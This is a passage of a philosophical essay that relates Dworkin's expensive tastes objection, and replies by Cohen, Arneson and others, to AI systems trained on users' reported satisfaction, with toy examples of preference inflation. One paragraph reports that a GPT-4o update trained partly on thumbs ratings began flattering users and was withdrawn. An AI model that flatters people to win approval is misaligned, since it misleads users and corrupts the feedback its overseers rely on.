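# Expensive tastes and AI trained on stated satisfaction: whether rewarding AI for human welfare invites inflated preferences

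## Dworkin's objection and the training of AI on human feedback

The expensive tastes objection is an argument in political philosophy against the view that justice means making people equal in welfare, that is, in how well their lives go for them. If equal contentment were the goal, someone who needs champagne to be content would have a claim to a larger income than someone who is content with beer, and few people believe that. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the argument in *What Is Equality?* (1981), an essay on how a community should divide money and other goods. About forty years later, AI companies began to train chatbots on people's reactions to their responses. An AI system that aims at people's satisfaction might likewise do more for those who are, or claim to be, the hardest to satisfy.

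Dworkin asks how a man of some wealth should divide his estate among his children in his will. One child is blind, and another is a playboy with expensive tastes. A third wants to go into politics, which takes a lot of money. A fourth is a poet who needs very little, and a fifth is a sculptor who works in expensive material.

That depends on what he wants his children to be equal in. Under equality of welfare, he moves resources among them until no further transfer would make them more equal in welfare, so he has to consider how they differ and will leave them unequal sums. Under equality of resources, he moves resources until no further transfer would make their shares of the total more equal. If the children start with about the same wealth, he may well divide the money into five equal shares, without having to ask how happy it will make each of them.

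Pursuing equal welfare and pursuing equal resources lead to different policies only when somebody knows what people want. Dworkin points out that a government that favours equal welfare, but knows nothing about its citizens' tastes, might sensibly settle for equal incomes. This point matters more for AI than for tax policy, because training on feedback largely consists of collecting information about what people like.

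Equality of welfare has a good deal going for it. Money is worth having for what it does for people, so a father who evens out the bank balances and ignores the lives seems to have confused means with ends. The view also explains why the blind child should get more than the poet: it takes more to bring that child to the same level. Unfortunately the explanation fits the playboy just as well. He too needs more to reach the level of his siblings, and yet it does not seem fair that he should get more on that account. (The politician and the sculptor fall somewhere in between, in Dworkin's view.)

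*Dworkin's Paradox* (2012) treats this as an inconsistency in the logic of welfare egalitarianism, because anyone who accepts the claim of the handicapped on the ground that they need extra resources has accepted the claim of expensive tastes for the same reason. This argument is a little too quick, since one could count shortfalls in welfare that come from a handicap but not those that come from a taste in drink. Dworkin leaves room for such a compromise when he introduces the problem. But anyone who adopts it must explain how to sort the sources of dissatisfaction, and why to sort them that way.

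### What counts as welfare

So far "welfare" has covered two things. Some theories treat it as a conscious state, which Dworkin calls enjoyment. He uses the word broadly, to include what people get from a harrowing play as well as from a good meal. Other theories treat welfare as success in fulfilling one's preferences, goals and ambitions. The two often go together, but a poet who writes in constant misery may still fulfil their preferences rather well, because they think any other life would have been a failure.

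Preferences can also extend beyond a person's own life. Dworkin imagines Charles, who cares about the survival of every species and little else. When a useful government dam wipes out a small fish called the snail darter, Charles is so disappointed that only a vast sum of public money could bring his preference satisfaction back to the general level. Dworkin does not think equality requires the payment. He would also not count preferences about how much other people should have, since otherwise a bigot could demand compensation for living in a society that treats people of another race as equals.

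People can report different levels of satisfaction even when they enjoy their lives about equally. In another of Dworkin's examples, Jack and Jill have equal resources and enjoy their days about equally, but Jill has been persuaded by Nietzsche and rates her life low. Dworkin sees no reason here to move money from Jack to Jill. The two may also mean different things by a label such as "great success". Dworkin treats this as a translation problem that a longer conversation could solve, but an AI company that collects ratings from strangers does not usually have that conversation.

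### From judgements to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that nobody can write down in full. It relies on people being far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic method. Developers begin with a language model that can follow a user's instructions. They collect people's judgements of its outputs, typically by showing someone two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They fit a reward model to these judgements, which is a function that predicts, as a single number, how much people would approve of a given answer to a given prompt. Then they have the language model write many answers, score each with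 the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) is the reward for answer A and r(B) the reward for answer B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is three points higher, about 95%. Developers fit the reward function by looking for the one that makes a large set of recorded choices most probable.

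Only the difference between two answers' rewards enters the formula, so adding ten points to every answer's reward changes nothing. The scale has no natural zero, and a reward of 4 does not represent an absolute level of welfare or anything else. The father in Dworkin's example, by contrast, wants to know how well off each child is.

The formula also assumes that a single reward underlies everyone's choices. This is a fair approximation when people roughly agree and sometimes make mistakes. When they disagree, there is no common taste to recover, so the fitted reward is some compromise among their different tastes. Halpern and colleagues therefore describe reward modelling in such cases as a form of preference aggregation. The pipeline uses an aggregation rule to combine many people's reports into one objective, whether or not anyone deliberately chose that rule.

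Training on human feedback mostly loses information about how strongly people feel. If each person gives a single comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same data as one split evenly into two passionate camps, with half choosing A and half choosing B. Researchers are looking for ways to recover this information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), for instance, uses how long labellers take to choose to estimate the average preference of a mixed population.

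### The signals in use

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which Lambert describes as also including fine-tuning on sample answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result. The expensive tastes problem hardly applies to verifiable tasks, because the answer to a sum is right or wrong regardless of what anyone prefers.

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies have trained models on several kinds of human feedback, some much closer to a measure of satisfaction than others. Comparisons by paid workers remain in use. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. Developers can also ask for a rating on a scale or a written critique. But paid annotators usually work from guidelines, and then their labels record how well an answer meets the guidelines rather than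 how much they enjoyed it, so annotators with expensive tastes who follow the guidelines don't report those tastes.

Users' own reactions are closer to what Dworkin had in mind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the existing reward signals. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. It suspects that several changes combined to cause the flattery and that the user feedback likely amplified it. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart emoji, which users of the Meta AI chatbot attach to roughly one message in a thousand. They chose the heart partly because it correlated with loyalty. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher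 on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. They present the heart as a practical proxy for satisfaction and do not claim to measure satisfaction itself. Neither a heart nor a thumb shows whether the person enjoyed the answer or got what they wanted from it, which are the two senses of welfare.

Training on written standards depends least on users' satisfaction. Anthropic aims the later training of Claude at the values in a document it calls a constitution. *Rubricon* (2026) reports an experiment in which a second language model checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to the given prompt, and the result became the reward. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that annotators in ordinary RLHF hold enormous power over how the system behaves, because their preferences change its outputs. With a constitution or a rubric,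 much of that power passes to whoever writes the text, and a user who wants more has to argue against the text or with its writers.

Most large systems mix these kinds of feedback. Meta combined its heart model with two reward models, one for helpfulness, trained on annotators' comparisons, and one for safety. So "an AI that maximises reported satisfaction" describes one part of current training better than it describes any whole product.

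### What people would be competing over

The central similarity to Dworkin's father is that if an AI system's objective depends on how satisfied people say they are, what it takes to satisfy each person can affect what the system does for them. The two cases are less alike in other respects, and some of the differences are large enough to determine whether there is a problem at all.

Standard RLHF is not designed to make people equally well off. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are the same, so a rule that only adds up welfare ranks the two answers equally, while a rule that favors equality ranks the first higher. A father who added up welfare might well leave the playboy less than the others, because each pound adds so little to his welfare. Dworkin was objecting to equality of welfare,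 so his objection does not automatically apply to every rule that takes welfare as its input.

Scarcity also matters to Dworkin's objection, because money that goes to the playboy cannot go to the poet. With a personal assistant, there may be little or nothing to divide. If one user wants every reply in rhyming couplets and gets them, the next user loses nothing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes matching one person's preferences from aggregating the preferences of many, which people often conflate when they talk about "human preferences". People compete only when their preferences are aggregated. Personalisation methods, which Halpern and colleagues survey, can fit a reward to an individual from a handful of choices and adapt a shared model accordingly. To the extent that these methods work, one user's demanding taste in prose style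 does not affect other users.

Some behaviour, though, a company settles once for everybody. A chatbot may have a single default tone, or a single threshold for refusing dangerous requests, and people who would prefer a different one have to live with it. Developers also normally penalise a model during training for drifting far from its starting point, so everything they want from it has to fit within a limited amount of change. In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues held the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, and gave the heart model a weight of zero, 0.1 or 0.3. In live tests, the version with a weight of 0.1 drew 9.7% more hearts than the version with zero, and the version with 0.3 drew 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell in both versions. This tradeoff was between objectives rather than people, but people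 who want different things from one model are subject to the same limit.

Because users share the same chatbot behaviour, their feedback can also include the preferences that Dworkin wanted to leave out. People can care about what a chatbot tells others, about politics or religion for example, apart from what it does for them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes roughly this kind of labeller, who cares how the finished system behaves and may misstate their preferences to influence it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens annotators and users to an electorate. A click does not show whether someone disliked the answer for themselves or the thought of someone else reading it.

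Computing time is scarce. One user is satisfied with a two-line reply, while another is satisfied only after a team of AI agents has spent an hour on the question. If a company allotted computing time to leave both equally satisfied, the second user would get far more of it, almost exactly like Dworkin's champagne drinker. Charging for heavier use reduces the problem, because people then pay for their own tastes. The problem would return in a public service, or in an office where many employees share one allowance.

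Lastly, users' aims can conflict in the world. An assistant that schedules a meeting for two people who both dislike mornings has to weigh their preferences against each other, so either can gain by convincingly claiming to loathe mornings. The same incentive arises when two users want the last table at a restaurant. Personalising the model does not help here, because the users are competing for something outside it.

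Even when people have something to compete over, a person needs enough influence to make the effort worthwhile. Each child in the example is one of five, but a user of a popular chatbot is one of many millions, so nobody is going to acquire an expensive taste just to sway the model with their ratings. The incentive seems more serious for organised groups, for a small pool of labellers who care about the outcome, and for a team that shares one assistant.

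An AI designer also has to deal with the practical difficulty of measuring welfare. Dworkin sets this difficulty aside because he wants to know whether equal welfare would be desirable if a society could achieve it. A designer who works from feedback has only people's reports of their satisfaction, and a report can go up because the person's tastes have changed or because the person has learned what to say.

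When an AI system takes its objective from several people's reports of how satisfied they are, and serving one person better means serving another worse, can someone gain a larger share of what the system does through preference inflation, and under which aggregation rules? A person can inflate their preferences by really acquiring a stronger or costlier taste, as Dworkin's character Louis sets out to do, or by a misreport, which is a report of preferences that differ from the ones the person has.

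## Why Dworkin would not pay for cultivated tastes, and what his critics reply

Imagine a society that has made everyone equal in welfare by giving them all the same amount of money. Louis then deliberately trains his taste in food and wine until he needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as well off as he used to be on ordinary meals. A government committed to equal welfare must now give him more money. That money has to come from everyone else, so his new taste leaves them all a little worse off.

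Louis is not lying about his needs, and his motive, to improve his life, is respectable. Dworkin does not think this strengthens his claim. In a passage that Knight (2009) quotes in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, Dworkin writes that Louis has, if anything, a less appealing claim than someone who tries an expensive pleasure on a whim and gets hooked.

Dworkin thinks there must be more reason to refuse Louis than the obvious one, that he brought the shortfall on himself. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, quotes Dworkin as saying that it would take "ingenuity" to explain the refusal without some idea of fair shares. Dworkin argues that Louis is asking for more than his fair share, and that "fair share" cannot mean whatever amount would make him as satisfied as other people. If it did, the money for claret would be part of his fair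 share and nobody could object. So people who think Louis is asking for too much must already be measuring shares in some other way, and Dworkin proposes to measure them in resources.

Dworkin uses another character, Jude, to cast doubt on the importance of choice, as Clayton (2000) explains in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*. Jude starts out with very modest desires, so a society that equalises welfare gives him less money than anyone else. Then he reads Hemingway and cultivates a taste for watching bullfights. He now needs more money to reach the average level of welfare, though still less than other people have. Jude chose his new taste as freely as Louis chose his, so if choosing a costlier taste were enough to forfeit any claim to more money, Jude would get nothing extra. But it seems harsh to refuse him a trip to Spain when everyone else already has more than he is asking for. Dworkin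 can explain the difference between the two cases, because Louis would end up with more than an equal share and Jude would not.

Earlier in his essay, Dworkin makes a similar argument about people's judgments of how successful their lives are overall. He suggests comparing how much each person can reasonably regret. Nobody can reasonably regret not having Methuselah's life span, or not having the life of someone with an unfairly large share of the world's wealth. But then we have to know what share of wealth a person is entitled to before we can say which of their regrets about money are reasonable.

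A defender of equal welfare might try to define reasonable regret without relying on fair shares, by saying that Jack cannot reasonably regret lacking a sum that would leave him with less to regret than others. This leads to an infinite regress. Jack has grand ambitions and always wants more than he has. To know whether he can reasonably regret not having another million dollars, we have to know how much he would reasonably regret if he had it. That depends on whether he could then reasonably want a second million, and so on.

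The defender could instead measure regret against an equal division of resources, then move money until everyone had equally little to regret. Dworkin replies that using this baseline means assuming everyone is entitled to an equal share, so anyone who lost money could complain of having less than they are entitled to.

Dworkin's objection is about fairness; he is not predicting that people will scheme to get more money. It would be just as strong if Louis were the only person who ever trained his palate. *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (Kaplow, 2020) questions whether anyone would choose such a taste, but Dworkin's objection would still hold, because it concerns what Louis would be owed if he did. An AI designer therefore cannot infer from Dworkin's argument that users will inflate their preferences. Whether they would gain by doing so is a separate question about incentives.

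### Rawls on responsibility for ends

The political philosopher John Rawls also refused to pay for expensive tastes. He wanted to judge people's shares by "primary goods", such as rights and income, which are useful to people with very different aims. In an essay that Cohen quotes, Rawls compares someone who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans to someone who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Under Rawls's proposal, the second person has no claim to a higher income.

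Rawls argues that citizens have some part in forming their own ends and preferences, so compensating them for expensive tastes would treat them as passive carriers of desires. He adds that people with cheaper tastes have presumably adjusted their likes and dislikes over the years to the income they could expect. It would be unfair to take money from them now to spare others the results of failing to plan ahead.

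Cohen finds this hard to reconcile with Rawls's view of effort. Rawls doubts that society should reward effort, because natural abilities and circumstances influence how willing a person is to make one, and nobody can separate the part that deserves credit from the part that is good fortune. People seem to be partly responsible for their tastes in much the same way, so Cohen asks why they should get no reward for their effort but have to pay the full cost of their expensive tastes. Rawls's argument works best for someone like Louis, who clearly could have done otherwise, and is weaker for someone who grew up with a costly taste.

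### Choice and luck

Two philosophers independently developed this point in 1989. They agreed with Dworkin that Louis should not get the money, but denied that Louis's case is a reason to stop caring about welfare.

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, objects that Dworkin treated two questions as one: whether to equalise what people end up with or only their opportunities, and whether to measure these in welfare or in resources. The answers combine into four possible views, and Arneson thinks Dworkin overlooked one of them, equal opportunity for welfare.

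To make this idea precise, Arneson pictures a person entering adulthood and draws their possible choices as a tree that branches at each decision. Every complete path through the tree is a possible life, with a certain expected amount of preference satisfaction. Two people have equivalent trees if their best paths offer the same expected satisfaction, their second-best paths do too, and so on down to the worst. Arneson also adjusts for people's ability to use their options. If a prudent choice requires a calculation that one of them cannot do, they don't have equal opportunities even though their trees are equivalent.

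Suppose Louis and his neighbour each have a best path worth 80 units of welfare and another worth 60. If Louis takes the path worth 60 by training his palate, he ends up 20 units behind a neighbour who took the better one. Under equal opportunity for welfare, nobody owes him the difference, because he could have had 80. Arneson treats him like a gambler who loses a high-stakes bet, or like someone who neglects their own welfare to save the whales. These people may have done nothing wrong, but they are responsible for the welfare they lose through their choices.

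Arneson counts as welfare only the satisfaction of preferences people have about their own advantage, and roughly only those they would have after calm and fully informed reflection. Someone who exchanges a preference for a better-considered one that is harder to satisfy does not necessarily lose welfare. Arneson therefore specifies that the expensive preference in his example is no better founded than the one it replaces, though Louis might deny that this is true of his taste for claret.

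Arneson also points out that people never fully control what causes their tastes, so in that sense they are never responsible for them. But they can often change their tastes now, with some effort or sacrifice. In those cases, he thinks society should give them at least enough to be as satisfied as others if they took reasonable steps to adapt.

Arneson later abandoned equal opportunity for welfare. In *Description of Research*, he credits Marc Fleurbaey with a decisive objection, which he first heard in 1996. Bert rides his motorcycle recklessly in a deserted place, without the accident insurance he could have bought. He crashes, and will spend the rest of his life in a vegetative state unless he has a cheap operation. Bert had fair opportunities and wasted them, so under Arneson's 1989 view justice does not require anyone to pay for the operation, but Arneson now thinks it does. He would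 decide such cases by how much a person stands to gain, how badly their life would otherwise go, and how deserving they are. Louis probably still would not get his claret under this view, but his choice to cultivate the taste would no longer be enough reason to refuse him.

Cohen would compensate people for disadvantages they could not help, but not for those that reflect their own choices. He therefore agrees with Dworkin that Louis should not be compensated, but for a different reason. Dworkin would not finance expensive tastes, whereas Cohen would refuse only if people chose to develop them.

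Dworkin and Cohen reach different conclusions about Paul and Fred. Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and he hates fishing and could not have helped hating it. Dworkin tests for equality of resources by asking whether anyone would prefer somebody else's bundle of goods to their own. Paul would not prefer Fred's, because he has as much money as Fred and could go fishing whenever he liked, so by this test their resources are equal. Cohen thinks equality requires a subsidy for Paul's photography, like the ones towns already provide for community leisure facilities.

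In Cohen's example, Paul's hobby, photography, is expensive because few people want to take pictures, so manufacturers cannot make the equipment as cheaply as fishing tackle. Dworkin thinks people can have a claim to redress when others' demand leaves them without satisfying work. Cohen finds it absurd to compensate someone because the work they would enjoy is not in demand, but refuse when the same kind of bad luck affects their hobby. Dworkin's reply, as Clayton reports it, is that other people's preferences help determine what it is fair for someone to have, and are not themselves a resource. If so, Paul is asking for protection from a price that reflects what he would take from others, which Dworkin thinks people should pay.

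Cohen thinks resources matter as well as welfare, so instead of adopting Arneson's view he proposes equal access to "advantage", which includes both. In one argument for including welfare, he describes a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards. Cohen argues that an egalitarian would supply the expensive medicine that prevents the pain, even though the man does not lack any ability to move. Clayton answers for Dworkin that the man would presumably like to have other people's painless arms, so Dworkin can recognise his complaint by comparing people's bundles of resources, including their bodies, without measuring anyone's welfare.

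Jude's case shows why Cohen counts resources as well as welfare. Under equal opportunity for welfare, Jude stays poor because he could have avoided developing a love of bullfights. Under equality of resources, he gets the same income as everyone else, which is more than he needs for average welfare. Cohen would give him enough to travel to Spain but expects him to accept somewhat less than the normal income, since he is unusually good at turning money into welfare. This seems a sensible compromise, but Cohen has no systematic way to weigh resources against welfare, and he admits he is uncomfortable with a victory that depends on such a mixed idea of advantage.

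Choice and luck are also hard to tell apart. Cohen mentions grumpy people, who need more than others to become a bit cheerful and who often may or may not be to blame for their grumpiness. Cohen's view may also lead into the problem of free will, which he thinks is tough luck for political philosophers. But he does not need a sharp line between choice and luck, because a choice can be more or less genuine. The more a person knew about the consequences when they chose, the less they have to complain about.

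### Whether the importance of an interest depends on its history

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a different reason why expensive tastes carry little weight. As Cohen reconstructs his argument, the fact that people sometimes choose to develop an interest shows that it is the sort of interest a person might never have had. It is therefore peripheral, however much it matters to the person who has it, and gives that person no urgent claim on others, whether or not they chose it. Scanlon's example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Strangers may have some reason to help him with the monument, but they have a stronger reason to help him get enough to eat, even if he cares equally about both.

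Cohen thinks it does matter how a person came to have an interest. He imagines two people with the same expensive interest, which neither can now give up. One took it up deliberately, knowing it would be expensive, and the other acquired it without realizing. Cohen would have more sympathy for the second person and would call helping the first charity. He also doubts that an interest must be widely shared to be urgent. Religion is an obvious counterexample, since many people have none, yet most of us think it especially important not to interfere with worship.

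Scanlon persuades Cohen to change his view in one respect. Some believers suffer from guilt that their religion teaches them to feel. They usually did not choose the religion, so Cohen's rule would compensate them for their guilt, which is an odd result. He therefore limits compensation to disadvantages that people did not choose and would choose not to suffer from. Believers would not choose to give up the guilt, because it is part of what they believe.

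The condition does not exclude lovers of Alban Berg's music who cannot afford to hear it. They would not give up the taste, but they would be very glad if concerts were cheaper, because the expense is no part of what they value in Berg. By contrast, someone whose religion required a monument because it was costly would have no claim to help in paying for it.

### Dworkin's reply

Dworkin answered Cohen in his book *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). He argued that a view based on choice collapses into equality of welfare. Louis cultivated his taste because of a deeper conviction about what would make his life better, and he did not choose that conviction. Anyone's reasons for cultivating a taste eventually rest on something unchosen. So if people are entitled to compensation for tastes that they are not responsible for having, they are entitled to compensation for all their expensive tastes, including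 Louis's taste for claret.

This follows only if we must also have chosen whatever led to a choice before that choice can count. Ordinary judgements of responsibility are less demanding. We hold a gambler responsible for losing a bet without asking whether they chose to be the sort of person who enjoys risk. Cohen also argues that choice comes in degrees, so Louis may not be wholly responsible for his taste but is surely more responsible than someone who ate plovers' eggs as a child. Arneson had conceded in 1989 that equal opportunity for welfare amounts to equal welfare if hard determinism is true, that is, if our actions have prior causes that leave no room for free choice. Even then, as Knight reports, Cohen maintains that the two views would differ in principle. Someone who pays Louis because he could not help his taste would stop paying if it turned out that he could.

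So the collapse argument seems to establish less than Dworkin wanted, unless there is no free choice at all. But he has a deeper objection that does not depend on free will. He distinguishes causing something from having to bear its costs, and thinks people should bear the costs of the tastes they endorse, whether or not they chose them. He says it would be bizarre to ask for compensation for the bad luck of finding Mozart more intriguing than hip-hop, since a person who endorses a taste does not regard it as a misfortune.

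Dworkin makes an exception for some tastes that people wish they didn't have. He describes someone who finds tap water unbearable, sees no good reason for this, and would rather be rid of the taste. The taste gets in the way of what the person wants to do with their life, so in principle it can count as a handicap and justify compensation. Cohen had objected that people who need more heating than others to keep warm would lose out under Dworkin's theory. The same exception probably covers them, since few of them think feeling the cold makes their lives better.

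Clayton develops the main idea into a test of good faith, under which people may cite as disadvantages only what they treat as disadvantages in their own lives. Suppose David and Michael both love football and are equally well off. Michael then acquires a taste for cricket, which costs more to satisfy. He ends up with less welfare but thinks his life has become more successful than David's. It would be strange for Michael to claim that he is now worse off and demand money from David. Clayton (2002), in *Liberal Equality and Ethics*, applies the same reasoning to Louis, who cares so little about his level of welfare that he would not develop cheaper tastes to raise it.

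This argument is strong against anyone who regards the taste itself as the misfortune, but less convincing when the complaint is about the price. In an example of Arneson's, two badly off tribes receive the same government subsidy. One uses a psychedelic made from the peyote cactus in its ceremonies, and the other uses an alcoholic drink made from a different cactus. If the price of the psychedelic suddenly rises, its users can ask for a larger subsidy without wishing they had the other tribe's religion. Paul can likewise say that he is glad to love photography and sorry that it costs so much. Clayton answers that Paul must compare himself with Fred. If Paul thinks his own life is no less successful than Fred's, he may be unlucky compared with how things might have been, but he is not worse off than Fred. Cohen's supporters can reply that Paul may well think his life is less successful, since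 he can rarely take photographs.

### Cohen's later view

In a 2004 essay, "Expensive Taste Rides Again", Cohen made two changes to his position, which Knight examines. Cohen says explicitly in the essay that what matters is whether people are responsible for how expensive a taste is. Knight illustrates this with Steve, who cultivates a taste for steak when a steak and a hamburger both cost £2. The price of steak then rises to £10, which Steve could not have foreseen. Steve chose the taste but had bad luck with the price, so Cohen would compensate him.

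The other change brings Cohen closer to compensating Louis. He separates "brute" tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from tastes that rest on a judgement that something is valuable. He used to say that people must pay for any expensive taste they chose to develop. He now thinks this is unfair when the taste rests on such a judgement, because it is unreasonable to expect people to turn away from what they believe is worthwhile. Dworkin had argued that the same kind of judgement was a reason to refuse compensation.

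Louis cultivates his taste to make his life better, so he seems to be acting on a value judgement and should get his claret under this rule. Cohen hints that he would still refuse people who acquire a taste out of snobbery, or who gamble on being able to afford it. But Knight finds this puzzling, because a snob is acting on a value judgement too.

Knight argues that Cohen can refuse compensation to hardly anybody. Someone who sets out to acquire an expensive taste for Diet Coke must see some value in doing so. If he only tried a glass to find out what it was like, he was acting on the judgement that he ought to find out. Even a man who makes all his decisions by rolling dice believes in living that way. Only a person who drinks on pure impulse makes no value judgement, and it would be odd to treat him more harshly than people who thought about it. Cohen can avoid these results by counting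 only judgements about the taste itself, but Knight thinks this line would be arbitrary. Without it, Cohen's theory comes very close to equality of welfare, and Dworkin's original objection applies again.

This criticism seems to me correct about Cohen's 2004 view, but it does not affect his 1989 view. Knight suggests returning to the earlier view and leaving open whether acting on a strong conviction makes a person less responsible for the result. Volacu and Dervis (2016), in *Pluralist welfare egalitarianism and the expensive tastes objection*, try another approach, in which fairness constrains the pursuit of equal welfare. They suggest that this can separate the expensive tastes that merit compensation from those that do not.

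### What each view requires one to know

Applying Arneson's 1989 view or Cohen's requires knowing whether Louis chose his taste, what he knew about its cost when he did, and whether he could unlearn it now. Cohen's later view also requires knowing what Louis valued before he acquired the taste, since a conviction formed afterwards does not explain why he acquired it. Arneson accepts that public agencies would be "staggeringly ignorant" of the relevant facts, and that people would not trust a government with the power to collect them. He thinks officials could still recognise people whose prospects are very grim, and could use people's shares of resources as a rough guide to the rest. An AI company that collects thumb and heart ratings knows even less, because two users with the same taste give the same feedback whether they grew up with it or cultivated it last year.

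To apply Scanlon's view, one needs to know what a person's interest is in and how important such things generally are in people's lives. How the interest arose and how strongly the person feels it are not enough to determine its weight. An official could rank food above monuments without interviewing anybody, though someone would have to defend the ranking to people who care more about monuments.

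Applying Dworkin's exception for unwanted tastes requires knowing whether a person endorses the taste. This is easier to ask about than the taste's history, but someone who wanted more money could say that they hated their love of claret. Cohen's discussion of cravings suggests that we could check by offering the person a free and painless cure and seeing whether they take it.

Apart from such exceptions and compensation for handicaps, someone who only has to divide money equally doesn't need to know about anyone's tastes. Louis's share will stay the same no matter how vividly he describes his feelings about plovers' eggs.

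## When acquiring a costly taste pays and when only claiming one does

An expensive taste leaves its holder worse off on any given budget, so there seems to be little reason to want one. Kaplow calls choosing to acquire one "prima facie irrational". If he is right, people like Louis pose less of a problem for a society that equalises welfare than philosophers have assumed.

In Kaplow's sense, a taste is expensive only if the person who has it needs a bigger budget to reach the same welfare as someone without it. A taste for expensive things need not meet this definition. Suppose one person likes a drink that costs $5 a bottle and another likes one that costs $10. If each $10 bottle does its buyer twice as much good as a $5 bottle does the other person, the two are equally well off on the same budget, and there is nothing to compensate. Whether a taste is expensive can also change with the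 number of people who share it, as with Paul's photography.

Compensation does not give people a reason to acquire an expensive taste. A government that makes up part of the shortfall still leaves them worse off than they were. One that keeps everyone fully equal in welfare leaves them indifferent at best. A utilitarian government, which tries to maximize total welfare, may even reduce their income. Kaplow points out that if an extra dollar does less for people with expensive tastes, total welfare grows when the dollar goes to someone else. They would then lose from both the taste and the smaller income. People would do better to acquire cheap tastes, and everyone would be better off if everyone did.

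All this assumes that people really acquire the taste. Someone who only claims to have it can collect the compensation and spend it on the cheap tastes they still have.

### Ann and Ben

In a made-up example, Ann and Ben share an AI assistant at work, and their employer has 100 units of computing time to divide between them. Each person's welfare is x/c, where x is the number of units they get and c is the number of units their taste requires for one unit of welfare. At first c is 1 for both, so equal welfare requires 50 units each, and each has a welfare of 50.

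Ben now actually acquires a taste with c = 3. To make their welfare equal again, the employer has to give him three times as much computing time as Ann, 75 units for him and 25 for her. Both end up with a welfare of 25. Ben has more computing time than before but half the welfare, and Ann has lost half of hers through no choice of her own.

Suppose instead that Ben only claims c = 3. He gets the same 75 units, but each unit still gives him a full unit of welfare, so his welfare is 75. Ann has 25, as she would if his taste were real. The lie moves 25 units of welfare from Ann to Ben but leaves the total at 100, whereas the real taste would halve it.

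An employer who has only Ben's reports cannot tell the two cases apart. Ben does not even have to describe his taste. If he has 50 units and rates his satisfaction at 17 when it is really 50, anyone who works out c from his ratings will conclude that he needs about three times as much as Ann.

He also has no reason to stop at 3. Claiming c = 9 would get him 90 units, and claiming c = 99 would get him 99. Ann can exaggerate too. If they both claim c = 3, they are back to 50 units each, although both now appear badly off by their own claims. If the employer caps the claims, each does best to claim the maximum, whatever the other claims, and they end up with equal shares.

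This outcome is harmless only if everybody lies. If 100 people share 5,000 units and 99 of them claim c = 3 when their real c is 1, the one honest person gets about 17 units and each of the others gets about 50.

In a group of this size, acquiring an expensive taste lowers a person's own welfare very little. If everyone else has c = 1 and reports it honestly, and Ben acquires c = 3, equal welfare gives him 147 units and lowers everyone's welfare to about 49. With an equal share of 50 units and no compensation, his welfare would have fallen to 17. The other 99 people lose about one unit each, or 97 in total, which is nearly all of the 100 extra units he would need to keep his welfare at 50. If he only claims c = 3, he gets the same 147 units and a welfare of 147.

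So Kaplow is right that Ben gains nothing from actually acquiring a costly taste, at least as the employer measures welfare. But Ben has lost most of his reason to avoid one. Kaplow compares this to insurance. Fully insured people would still not seek out expensive tastes, but they might take less care to avoid developing them.

### Tastes that people value for other reasons

When a taste lowers Ben's welfare by only one unit, a fairly weak motive is enough to make him want it. Kaplow finds that many philosophers who discuss expensive tastes never ask what the motive might be. In Dworkin's example, Louis's motive is simply to have a better life.

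This makes sense if Louis's idea of a better life includes things that the official measure of welfare omits. Dworkin argues that nearly everyone values enjoyment but almost nobody pursues only enjoyment, and that people differ in how much of it they would give up for other things. For instance, two scholars may both value creative work, while only one would sacrifice much of their social life for it. A policy that makes people equal in enjoyment can leave them very unequal in things they value more than enjoyment.

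Suppose the employer measures only enjoyment, and Ben values having refined standards as much as 10 units of enjoyment. On a fixed share of 50 units, he would not acquire the taste, because he would lose 33 units of enjoyment. In the group of 100 with equal enjoyment, he loses only one unit, which leaves him about 9 ahead. Acquiring the taste is then rational for him and requires no lying, but the others together lose 97 units.

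A complete measure of welfare would remove this incentive. If the employer counted the 10 units that Ben gets from his refinement, equal welfare would give him 118 units of computing time instead of 147, and everyone's welfare would be 49.3. Ben started at 50, so he would do better to keep his old taste. He would gain from acquiring the new one only if he valued refinement at more than 33 units, and then he would want it even with a fixed share of computing time. The others would also gain in that case. If he valued it at 40, for example, he would need only 31 units of computing time to be as well off as everyone else, and the others could share what he gave up.

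This suggests that honest users can also cause problems for an AI system trained on ratings. An editor who trains herself to notice weak sentences will enjoy an assistant's ordinary answers less. She may think the loss is worth it because she now writes better. A system that tries to equalise users' satisfaction with its answers would spend more effort on her and less on her colleagues, without counting what she gained. Ratings of answers cover a small part of what people care about, so they probably often miss gains like hers.

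### When the rule adds up welfare

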